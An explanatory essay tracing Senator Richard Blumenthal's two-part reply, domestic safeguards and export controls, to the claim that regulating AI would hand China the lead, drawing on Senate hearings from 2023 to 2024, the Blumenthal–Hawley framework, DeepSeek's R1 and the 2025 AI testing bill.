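# Richard Blumenthal's answer to the claim that regulating AI would hand the lead to China

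## The race argument and Blumenthal's first answer, May 2023

Richard Blumenthal is a Democratic senator from Connecticut who had been a federal prosecutor and, for 20 years, the state's attorney general. In 2023 he chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, where the senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri.

The subcommittee took up artificial intelligence in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Blumenthal wanted binding rules for the companies that build such systems. Opponents of such rules often make the race argument, that regulation would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Blumenthal eventually gave a two-part answer, that safeguards at home support American leadership and that limits on technology exports hold China back. He gave the first part at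 a hearing on 16 May 2023.

### The steps of the race argument

The race argument has four steps: safety rules slow American AI companies, China does not slow down, the lead in AI therefore passes to China, and losing that lead does more harm than the rules would have prevented. A critic has to dispute at least one step, and the choice matters because each step needs different evidence.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."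 President Trump used the same reasoning in May 2026, when he called off signing an order on testing new models and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has given one of the stronger versions of the race argument. Thierer (2025), in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, told a House subcommittee that computing and the internet had been "born free" under the light rules of the 1990s, and that American firms came to lead the world. The digital economy accounted for more than $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs in 2022. Europe, he said, had wrecked its own technology sector by regulating heavily. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the United States in under five months of 2025, and asked the members to picture a founder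 in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats.

Thierer also supported the fourth step, arguing that existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights, product defects and recalls already cover the harms people fear from AI, so new rules would prevent little more. If he is right, new rules would not be worth even a small loss of speed.

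Thierer offered less evidence for the first two steps. Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides regulation, including access to capital and the size of the home market, and he did not separate these causes. He cited China's rapid advances but did not discuss the rules that Chinese companies face. He also had a different target from Blumenthal. He wanted Congress to block state AI laws temporarily, and he left room for a national framework. A single federal rule would not create the patchwork of state laws that worried him most.

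Two policy tools, licensing and export controls, come up throughout the dispute. Licensing requires a developer to register with a public body and meet its conditions. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators as OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023) compared it to the licenses common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A license holder might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt strong security measures. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring technology to named countries. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Developers need many such chips to train AI models, so the controls delay Chinese developers, whereas any delay from licensing would fall on American ones.

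### Safeguards and trust

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said in his own voice that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation" and that "accountability is not a burden," according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). His later answers rest on this claim.

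Blumenthal argued that companies earn public trust when they must answer for their products, and that this trust lets the country move ahead both in technology and science and in promoting its democratic values. Without trust, he said, "we may well lose both." This reverses the first step of the race argument, because it treats a lack of rules as the danger to American leadership. But his opening statement did not mention China, and he presented the point as a general truth about innovation.

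Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Scorecards, which he compared to nutrition labels, would let customers choose products based on safety. Companies would be liable for harm. He also wanted to restrict or ban some uses, such as commercial invasions of privacy. Apart from the bans, these safeguards leave a company free to keep building.

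Altman largely agreed. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee panel that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, and that he would add safety tests and independent audits. Blumenthal was impressed, and Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him telling reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs."

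Altman made the race argument most directly at the hearing. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who had concluded that Congress must create an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman first said that it might hold American companies back while "China or somebody else makes faster progress." He then said that it might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller firm could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

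Altman still supported licensing, but he treated the danger from China as a reason to keep it narrow. He proposed basing the requirement on what a model can do, such as whether it could help create novel biological agents, though he granted that the amount of computation used to build it would be easier to measure. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for licensing or registration of the most capable models and promised to help maintain American leadership. Two years later, he told senators that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down," as Fortune (2025) reported.

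Thierer's institute, the R Street Institute, thought that even careful drafting could not fix AI licensing. Its reply to the hearing, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, argued that developers update AI systems every week or even every day, so a formal audit could be out of date before the auditor finished it. Each required approval would also give opponents of AI a chance to block progress, and developers might move to other countries. This is a better argument against Blumenthal's position than Thierer's testimony, since it concerns federal licensing and names a cause of delay. It is still a forecast, and it assumes that licensing would cover routine updates. Altman had said that OpenAI tests completely new models extensively but runs only some of the tests on small changes.

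### What Blumenthal conceded

Blumenthal made several of his critics' points himself. After Welch's questions, he warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger" and shut out competitors. Understanding AI made the same complaint about the license Altman proposed, saying it could protect Google and OpenAI from startups that wanted to train their own models.

He was blunter about regulators, telling the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He added, "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures." His examples included the Food and Drug Administration, which the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, another witness, had just offered as a model for reviewing AI systems before release. This matters to the trust argument because a weak regulator could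 delay companies and still give the public no good reason to trust them. Blumenthal's claim therefore holds only for safeguards that someone competent enforces, and in May 2023 he had no agency to point to.

As a member of the Armed Services Committee, Blumenthal had attended classified briefings on AI. He called the national security threats from adversaries "very real and urgent" and mentioned that China had come up, but said, "We're not going to deal with them today." The first hearing therefore produced a case for safeguards but no policy toward China. He did not offer one in his written follow-up to Altman either, where he asked how AI companies should compensate the artists, journalists and scientists whose work they use for training.

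### "The world won't wait"

Blumenthal made his most direct statement about rivals unprompted, near the end of the hearing. Hawley had raised a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Marcus had signed it, but he told the Senate Judiciary Committee members that he cared more about delaying mass release until developers could show that a system was safe. Altman thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach because nobody had said what would happen after the six months. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical.

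Blumenthal then said that "the world won't wait." He argued that scientists elsewhere were not going to pause and that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead." He accepted "safeguards and protections," but said a "flat stop sign" would leave him "very, very worried." He twice compared such a stop to sticking one's head in the sand.

Blumenthal himself made the race argument against a pause. He accepted outright that rivals will keep going whatever America does, and his worry about a pause implies that it would cost the United States ground that others would then gain. But he denied that safeguards such as testing, disclosure and liability would cost the United States ground, and so he rejected the conclusion that they would hand the lead to China.

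He did not dispute the fourth step. Someone could accept that safeguards slow development somewhat and still think them worthwhile. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the China factor in American AI policy, argues that America's lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails "even if it stifles innovation." Evidence of delay would not refute that position, but it would weaken Blumenthal's, because he said that there was no conflict to begin with.

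Blumenthal's answer then depends on whether safeguards can be separated from a pause, and in practice the two can take the same amount of time. Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which is as long as the halt the letter asked for. A law requiring such tests would keep a finished product off the market for a similar period.

In reply to Blumenthal's remark, Marcus distinguished research from release at massive scale. He said research must continue to keep pace with foreign rivals, but a company might offer a system to one million or ten million people, find the faults, and only then offer it to a hundred million. Blumenthal did not take up the distinction at the hearing, though it would have made his position clearer. Delaying release can also slow research, because a company that cannot sell a model loses revenue and misses what it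 would have learned from users, both of which help it develop the next model.

### Trust and speed

Blumenthal supported the trust claim mainly with the history of social media. He said Congress had faced the same choice with those platforms and "failed to seize that moment," which resulted in predators, toxic content and danger to children. Several colleagues agreed. *Understanding AI* questioned whether Congress could have foreseen the problems 10 or 20 years earlier and noted that there was still no consensus on how to solve them.

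If Blumenthal's account of social media is accurate, it shows that an industry can do serious harm when lawmakers stand back. It also gives some support to his fear for democratic values, given what senators said that day about disinformation and elections. But it does not show that the United States lost technical ground, and on the narrow question of speed, his main precedent supports the other side. American social media companies grew into some of the largest in the world while the public came to distrust them, and Thierer counts the same light-touch decades as a triumph of policy.

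The claim looks stronger if leadership means something other than having the most capable model first. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding presented to another Senate committee that September, distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity for diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through the economy. It argues that China looks far weaker at diffusion. Trust plausibly matters a great deal to diffusion, since a hospital or bank will not use an AI system it distrusts, however advanced the system is. But Blumenthal did not draw this distinction, and people who make the race argument are often worried about who builds the most capable models first, and public labels and audits do not speed up training.

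Blumenthal also did not argue that America had time to spare. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, made that case in *Foreign Affairs*. According to CSET, she called the fear that regulation would hand China the lead overblown, since Chinese systems lagged and relied heavily on American research. If the gap is wide enough, a modest delay would not let China overtake America.

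The best evidence for Blumenthal's distinction came later, from China. In mid-2023 the Chinese government introduced a binding rule on generative AI, which produces text and images. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, companies must register their models and test them on thousands of politically and socially sensitive questions before public release, and a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The rule slowed firms down, as the first step of the race argument predicts, but the leading Chinese companies still largely caught up with their American competitors over the following years.

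Sheehan does not credit the rule for that. He puts far more weight on researchers, capital and computing power, and he thinks the same fundamentals have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. One country's experience with rules written largely for censorship cannot settle how much of a burden an American license would be, but it is evidence against Blumenthal's flat claim in his opening statement that safeguards impose no burden. It fits his later remark much better, because China regulated without pausing, and the months its companies lost did not decide the race.

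## Export controls and licensing in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023–2024

Blumenthal set aside the subject of China at his first AI hearing but returned to it on 25 July 2023, when the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. By September, he and Hawley had a written plan that combined domestic licensing with export controls, which became the second part of his answer to the claim that regulation would hand China the lead.

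### The July hearing

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House a few days before Blumenthal spoke at a Senate Judiciary Committee panel hearing. He told the panel that the promises on security testing and transparency showed that his goals were achievable and "will not stifle innovation," and said that avoiding this had to be an objective. In the same speech he called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable." A company can sign a vague promise without changing its release schedule, so the commitments are weak evidence of how a binding rule would affect innovation.

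Russell said there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation," because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. That may be true of a product's quality, but a rival could still get ahead by releasing a more capable and less safe system first. Amodei was more careful when Blumenthal asked whether a duty to report serious failures would inhibit innovation. He thought it would not, but said that many other areas involved important tradeoffs.

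Blumenthal asked which country came closest to the United States in developing AI, and whether it was China. Russell named the United Kingdom, the home of Google's DeepMind laboratory. He had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the current threat. He said Chinese developers had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as the American originals, and the government was ruining a fairly good academic sector with publication targets. He had met 50 leading Chinese startups at an event in Tianjin, and about 40 of them sold mainly to state security. China was therefore strongest at recognizing faces, voices and the way people walk. But he added that China openly aimed to lead the world and probably spent more public money on AI than the United States did.

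Blumenthal answered that it is hard to build a superhuman thinking machine "if you don't allow humans to think." He did not argue that America's lead over China gave it time for safety rules, which was probably wise, since the lead did not last.

Bengio wanted the United States to work with allies, perhaps starting with the G7, on defenses against dangerous AI. He also wanted basic safety rules that every country would follow, and he wanted to negotiate them with China first. In his opening statement, Blumenthal had noted that China "apparently agrees that AI should not govern the use of nuclear warfare." Neither country loses ground to the other under a rule that both accept. But Blumenthal cited no signed agreement, and both governments have their own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, so their agreement on that point is a poor guide to whether China would match American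 rules on testing.

### Slowing the rival

Amodei did not answer the question about competitors, but his opening remarks made the clearest case for combining safeguards with export controls. He wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips to the finished models on company servers. He also wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release. He said controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead.

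Export controls are a response to the race argument's assumption that China does not slow down. Suppose testing and licensing delay American models by six months, and a chip shortage delays Chinese models by a year. The American lead then grows by six months, even though the safeguards slowed American companies as critics predicted. A government that fears losing its lead can therefore restrict its rival's access to chips instead of exempting its own companies from safety rules.

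The argument for export controls fits awkwardly with Blumenthal's claim that safeguards and innovation do not conflict, because a country needs breathing room only if its standards take time. His answer works better if its main claim is that trust makes up for the time safeguards take, with export controls as a fallback that might do so if trust does not.

Export controls do not give anyone a reason to adopt safeguards. Someone who cares only about the size of the lead over China would choose export controls and no domestic rules, which in the example would widen the lead by the full year. Blumenthal still has to show that the safeguards prevent enough harm to justify giving up six months of that lead.

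### What the framework contains

Blumenthal and Hawley published their plan in September 2023 as a one-page outline for legislation. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting serious failures. The oversight body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general share its enforcement powers.

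The plan would also make AI companies liable for harm. Victims could sue over breaches of privacy or civil rights, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. Consumers would have a right to be told when AI makes a decision about them and to have a human review it, and generative AI involving children would be strictly limited.

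The remaining part, a single sentence on national security and international competition, calls for Congress to use export controls, sanctions and "other legal restrictions" to limit transfers of AI technology to China, Russia, other adversary nations and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The limits would cover advanced AI models, "hardware and related equipment," and other technologies, which includes chips and the machines that make them. Sanctions can go further than export controls by barring Americans from all dealings with a particular person, company or government.

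The clause does not reduce American companies' duties. A developer would still need a license at home, and it or its suppliers would lose some sales abroad.

Blumenthal gave a different reason for the clause when he presented the plan to the Senate Judiciary Committee panel on 12 September. He said it would ensure the United States was not helping China, Russia and other adversaries interfere in American democracy or violate human rights. Preventing abuse and keeping a technical lead can require different controls. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified that China already led the world in facial recognition, so withholding American versions would do little to stop Chinese surveillance. The best way to protect the lead is to restrict the chips developers need to train the most capable models, whatever the buyer plans to do with them.

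### What the framework leaves open

The outline does not define "sophisticated" or "advanced," so it leaves open which models need a license and which ones a company may not export. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked the September witnesses whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or set a fixed threshold of capability. Smith called this one of the critical questions and gave an example that makes both options look inadequate. A university researcher might build a cheap model that does only four things well and is too small to meet a threshold based on size, and someone might use it to design a virus that could spread around the world.

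Ossoff also asked who would need the license. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, which a developer would obtain before release, much as Boeing must have a new aircraft certified before an airline can fly it. Developers might also have to tell an oversight body when a training run began and ended. Smith's approach would let companies keep training. The framework would require companies "developing" such models to register, but it does not say at what stage. The stage matters to the argument about a race with China because a rule that delays training directly slows research.

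The outline includes rules against conflicts of interest for the oversight body, but it doesn't specify the body's name, budget, staff size or place in the government. Blumenthal had said in July that the name mattered less than enforcement power and resources, and in May he had warned that companies would outmaneuver a weak regulator.

The clause also omits models that a developer publishes for anyone to download, although Blumenthal had raised them in July. He and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, whose first version had leaked. The clause doesn't mention allies either, which is a serious gap for chip controls. Amodei had testified that a very large share of chips pass through Taiwan at some stage of production, so the United States cannot control that supply alone.

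### Why models are harder to control than chips

Making advanced chips requires rare equipment and large factories, and exported chips must physically cross a border, where officials can inspect the shipment and trace its buyer. Amodei told the July hearing that hardware had substantially more bottlenecks than software for this reason.

A trained model is a file of numbers. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, said in September that most very large models would fit on a big USB drive. Ossoff asked how anyone could police a model running on an offline device. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, replied that trying to track every model would require unprecedented government surveillance, and that even this would not work.

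American export rules mostly exempt published software, so a company can make a model available in every country by posting it online. A ban on posting models could raise free speech objections. In 2000, in a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Whether that protection extends to the numbers inside a model is a separate question, but Congress would have to expect a challenge.

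Amodei explained that companies that keep a model on their own servers can monitor how customers use it, change what it will do and cut off a user, but lose all these powers once they release the model file. Export controls could therefore work reasonably well for closed models, provided nobody steals them, but hardly at all for published ones. Bengio proposed that governments stop companies from releasing more large models, which the framework would not do, at least not explicitly.

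### Objections to export controls

Blumenthal defended export controls in September by comparing AI to nuclear technology. He said the United States works with other countries, including some adversaries, on nuclear safety, but still does everything it can to stop American companies from helping the Chinese and Russian nuclear programs. He called the October 2022 chip restrictions a first step. The comparison also addresses the fear that restricting China would rule out safety agreements with it, since Washington has long done both in the nuclear field.

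Dally rejected the comparison. He had already testified that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development." Other companies in the United States, Asia and Europe also make chips that can run AI, and he said customers who could not buy from Nvidia would go to them. But he also said American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use. If so, a buyer who has to switch pays more for the same training or gets less of it. Amodei's argument requires only that export controls delay a rival, which they can do without stopping it completely.

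Dally's other objection is harder to answer. He said software makes chips useful, and programmers write for the chips that most people use. If export controls pushed customers toward chips from another country (his example was Singapore), programmers would follow and leadership in the technology would move there, destroying the lead the controls were meant to protect. He offered no evidence that this was happening, and Nvidia stood to lose sales, but nobody at the hearing showed that he was wrong.

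Smith replied on moral grounds that a company should not sell something harmful just because a competitor otherwise would, and that if it loses business by protecting people's rights, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business." He said the same was true of a country. His reply accepts Dally's prediction and treats the loss as worth bearing. This position was also easier for Microsoft, which by Smith's account earned only 1.5 percent of its revenue in China. Blumenthal agreed that there was a "moral imperative" and said that countries that follow only economic or political interests are often shortsighted. The moral argument is a good reason to refuse sales to an abusive police force, but it does not show that refusing them keeps America ahead.

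Blumenthal himself raised another weakness. A Chinese developer might use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a cloud provider as most AI companies do. The framework limits the "transfer" of hardware, and renting may not count as a transfer. He supported Smith's proposal for "Know Your Customer" rules, modeled on banking rules that help stop criminals and terrorists from moving money. A cloud company would have to make sure that a customer leasing a supercomputer was not, for instance, the Chinese military. Smith wanted to link the controls on chips, cloud services and models. Under his plan, Nvidia could sell chips to a country that worried Washington if the chips went to a trusted data center that checked its customers and blocked certain uses.

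Ossoff doubted that any of this could work without international law. Blumenthal pointed to civil aviation and atomic energy, where he said other countries had adopted American practices, though not always with complete success. Smith expected cooperation among like-minded governments to come before any global system. Dally thought governments could regulate how people use a model but would struggle to regulate its creation, because developers who could not build one in America would build it elsewhere. This is the race argument applied to licensing. Export controls address only part of it, because they can deprive a developer in China of chips but do not stop other developers from moving to an allied country with lighter rules.

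Blumenthal asked how the country should "draw a line" on the hardware and technology that American companies may supply. He said the hearing would not resolve the question and invited suggestions from the audience.

### The 2024 hearing

A year later Blumenthal put the race argument to a panel of people who had worked in or helped to govern AI companies. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, records the hearing of 17 September 2024. Helen Toner of CSET, who had served on OpenAI's board until the previous November, proposed six measures:

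- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems
- research on measuring AI and making it safe
- independent audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer rules on liability

She said these basic steps "would in no way impede further innovation." Her list supports much of the framework, but it leaves out licensing, the part most likely to delay a release.

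Hawley, rather than Blumenthal, asked Toner about China. She told him that competition with China was a very important consideration but that people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate." She repeated her earlier point that China lagged, and added that it was regulating its own industry heavily, that its economy was troubled, and that American export controls limited its access to chips. The controls were therefore among her reasons for thinking that America could accept some regulation, which is close to Amodei's argument.

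Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether they worried that rules would impede innovation or put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. Toner granted that heavy-handed regulation could inhibit innovation, but said rules could also encourage it. She recalled that banks developed better security when the law made them pay for credit card fraud. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, preferred rules that set goals, such as privacy or fairness, and warned against dictating how developers build a system. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, pointed out that the heads of nearly all the major AI companies had asked for regulation, but added that their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken almost every bill.

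William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, connected domestic rules to the race with China most directly. He testified that for long periods OpenAI's security had been so weak that he or hundreds of other employees could have stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. If a foreign government stole such a system, the United States would lose its lead no matter how strictly it controlled chip sales. A security requirement for American developers would therefore help keep the lead even if it slowed them down. This is probably the best argument for Blumenthal's view that safeguards support American leadership, but it covers only one kind of safeguard. The framework also does not list protection against theft among its conditions for a license.

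Blumenthal's reply did not address this claim or mention China. He compared an AI disaster to a food company's listeria outbreak, which could damage other companies too, and said businesses had told him for decades that they wanted clear and stable rules. He spoke of achieving AI's promise with a "light touch." His summary of the framework at the start of the hearing had also left out export controls. In September 2023, he had hoped to pass a law by the end of that year. He now told the witnesses that he hoped the text of a bill would be ready "very, very shortly."

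## DeepSeek, the testing bill and chip sales, 2025–2026

The bill Blumenthal promised in September 2024 had still not appeared when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but it was low enough to alarm investors and members of Congress.

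R1 strengthened the race argument because it suggested that America had less time to spare. A six-month safety test would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but all of a six-month one. Helen Toner had argued that America's lead was wide enough to allow some regulation, and that case was harder to make after R1.

In the floor speech *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025), the Senate Democratic leader, repeated the description of R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He said the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead, and he wanted bipartisan work on AI to continue. Mark Warner of Virginia questioned whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), but he also wanted to keep China from getting America's most advanced models.

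### Two lessons from DeepSeek

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden-era policy. "We are in a global race for artificial intelligence," he told reporters, as quoted in NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*. Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their training plans and test results, but his administration never required them to get a license or wait for approval. It is hard to see how a reporting duty could have erased much of American companies' lead.

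Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Hawley called R1 a failure of export controls and wanted tighter ones. The history of the chips supports them. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2022 limits, and Washington did not ban sales of that chip to China until a year after those limits. DeepSeek's chief executive also said the ban on chip shipments was his biggest problem. R1 shows that a rival can do a great deal with the chips it has, but more chips might still have made a difference.

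Blumenthal does not appear to have commented publicly on DeepSeek at the time, so his later actions and statements are the best guide to his response. Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI ties with China, but that was Hawley's own proposal and is not evidence of Blumenthal's view.

### Altman's reversal and the state laws

Altman had recommended to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 that the government create an agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. Blumenthal thus lost his most useful witness. But Altman's change of mind is weak evidence about the merits of such a rule, because OpenAI had by then become a much larger company with more to lose from a delay.

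Opponents of regulation also used the race argument against state AI laws, which Thierer had worried would create a patchwork. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision, and Blumenthal voted with the majority. His vote is consistent with the 2023 framework, which included a possible enforcement role for state attorneys general, but it does not show how he would answer the claim that a patchwork of state laws helps China.

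Supporters of the block tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. The Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren urged their colleagues to oppose any version of the bill that contained the block. They argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate technology and should not give companies a "multi-year holiday from state oversight." Their argument is about harm at home, so it would not persuade someone who thinks that losing the lead to China is worse than anything the state laws prevent.

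### What the testing bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. Blumenthal had no agency to propose in May 2023, but he now proposed the Department of Energy. The department owns some of the world's fastest computers and runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experts who can work with secret material.

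The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the Biden order used. The developer would have to join the program and give the department whatever it requested, which could include the code, the training data and the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day.

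The department would carry out classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break a model's safety restrictions, and give the developer a report on the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

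The bill sets no safety criteria or pass mark. A developer who took part and supplied the documents could apparently release a model that the department had found dangerous, though Congress would learn of the danger and could then act. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* made the bill sound stricter on this point, describing a ban on release until a model meets the bill's safety criteria.

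The bill also does not ban training. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, but the ban applies only to "deploying," which means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore keep training models and use its newest one for its own research while the department tested it. This is close to Blumenthal's position in May 2023, when he accepted safeguards but rejected a pause.

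The bill leaves unclear how much time a developer would lose, which is its most important gap for the race argument. It does not say whether a developer that takes part must wait for the results, and it sets no deadline for the department to finish a test. The delay might be close to nothing if officials worked alongside the company's own testers, but it could last for months if the department had too few staff and insisted on finishing its test first.

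The bill has little on China. One of the "adverse AI incidents" that the program must study is the risk that a foreign adversary turns a system into a weapon, and the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries includes China. The opening statement lists economic competitiveness among several things that AI could help or harm. The bill has no counterpart to the 2023 framework's export-control clause, and it does not require developers to protect their models from theft, which William Saunders had told Blumenthal was a serious problem at OpenAI. The bill could even increase the risk of theft, because the Energy Department might hold copies of the weights of every leading American model. Classified handling would reduce that risk, but the bill has no specific rules for storing the weights.

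Blumenthal defended the bill as a way to protect the public. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quotes him as saying it would put a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The article also reports the White House's warning that regulation could hurt innovation and competition with China. Blumenthal's statement in the article did not address that warning.

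### Which models the threshold covers

DeepSeek's own model shows how the threshold works. The usual rule of thumb for training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Each active parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations for each token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program corrects it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the author's own estimate, its training compute was therefore

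6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The threshold is about 30 times higher. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 was too small to change the result.

This mostly favors smaller American firms. A startup could use nearly 30 times as much computation as DeepSeek did and still have no duties under the bill. The threshold therefore addresses the complaint, which Altman and Blumenthal both made in 2023, that rules can crush small companies and protect large ones. But the bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, and it does not say how much change is substantial. A small firm that adapted a very large published model might have to comply.

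The same threshold is a problem for Blumenthal's answer on China. R1, the model that alarmed Congress, would have been exempt. DeepSeek could have offered it to Americans without testing it, while an American company with a larger model would have had to join the program. An American model as small as V3 would also be exempt, so the rule does not favor foreign companies as such. But if American companies train most of the largest models, they will bear most of the burden. The threshold also misses dangerous models that are small and cheap, as Brad Smith had warned in 2023.

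Lowering the threshold would cover more efficient models but also more small firms. The bill lets the Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That protects companies from a regulator who keeps widening the rules, but it also makes the definition slow to change in a field that moves quickly. Later drafts kept the threshold at 10^26 operations, including *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a House bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That bill counts later training of an existing model toward the total, which the testing bill does not mention.

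Enforcing the ban abroad would be difficult even for a model above the threshold. The ban covers any person who deploys an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce, and it expressly includes publishing a model for download. A Chinese company with no American office or bank account could ignore the fines, though American cloud providers might refuse to host its model.

### A critic and a supporter

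*Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, acknowledged that the bill gives the department no power to regulate AI developers. It still called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme," because developers must hand over information or pay a penalty, and predicted that the scheme would become an active one. The prediction is reasonable, since the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements. The post also pointed out that the bill provides no new money. This may be the more damaging criticism, because Blumenthal said in 2023 that a regulator without money and expertise would fail. An underfunded program would also be slow, which is what people who make the race argument fear.

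Hawley argued for the bill mainly as a source of information, saying it would guarantee "common-sense testing" so that Congress and the public could be better informed. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), his office promised "real transparency," although the tests would be classified and the bill does not require the department to publish any results. The argument is still fairly strong, because both sides of the dispute have been guessing how long tests take and what they find, and a few years of results would replace some of the guesses. At least one other Republican was interested. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office, which covers many other areas of technology policy, has two sections with the same headings as the testing bill's main provisions.

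### Chip sales to China

The other half of Blumenthal's answer depends on keeping advanced chips away from China, but in December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip well suited to training AI models, in return for a 25 percent fee. In a letter of 12 December, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, senators noted that the decision came hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips. They asked whether the Commerce Department would approve a license to sell the H200 to DeepSeek. They also argued that because the chips were scarce, sales to China could leave fewer for American startups, universities and national laboratories.

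Seven Democrats signed the letter (Warren, Schumer, Andy Kim, Ron Wyden, Michael Bennet, Tim Kaine and Elissa Slotkin), but Blumenthal did not. This is weak evidence that he disagreed with it, since senators often write only on matters before their own committees, but the letter can't be cited as his position.

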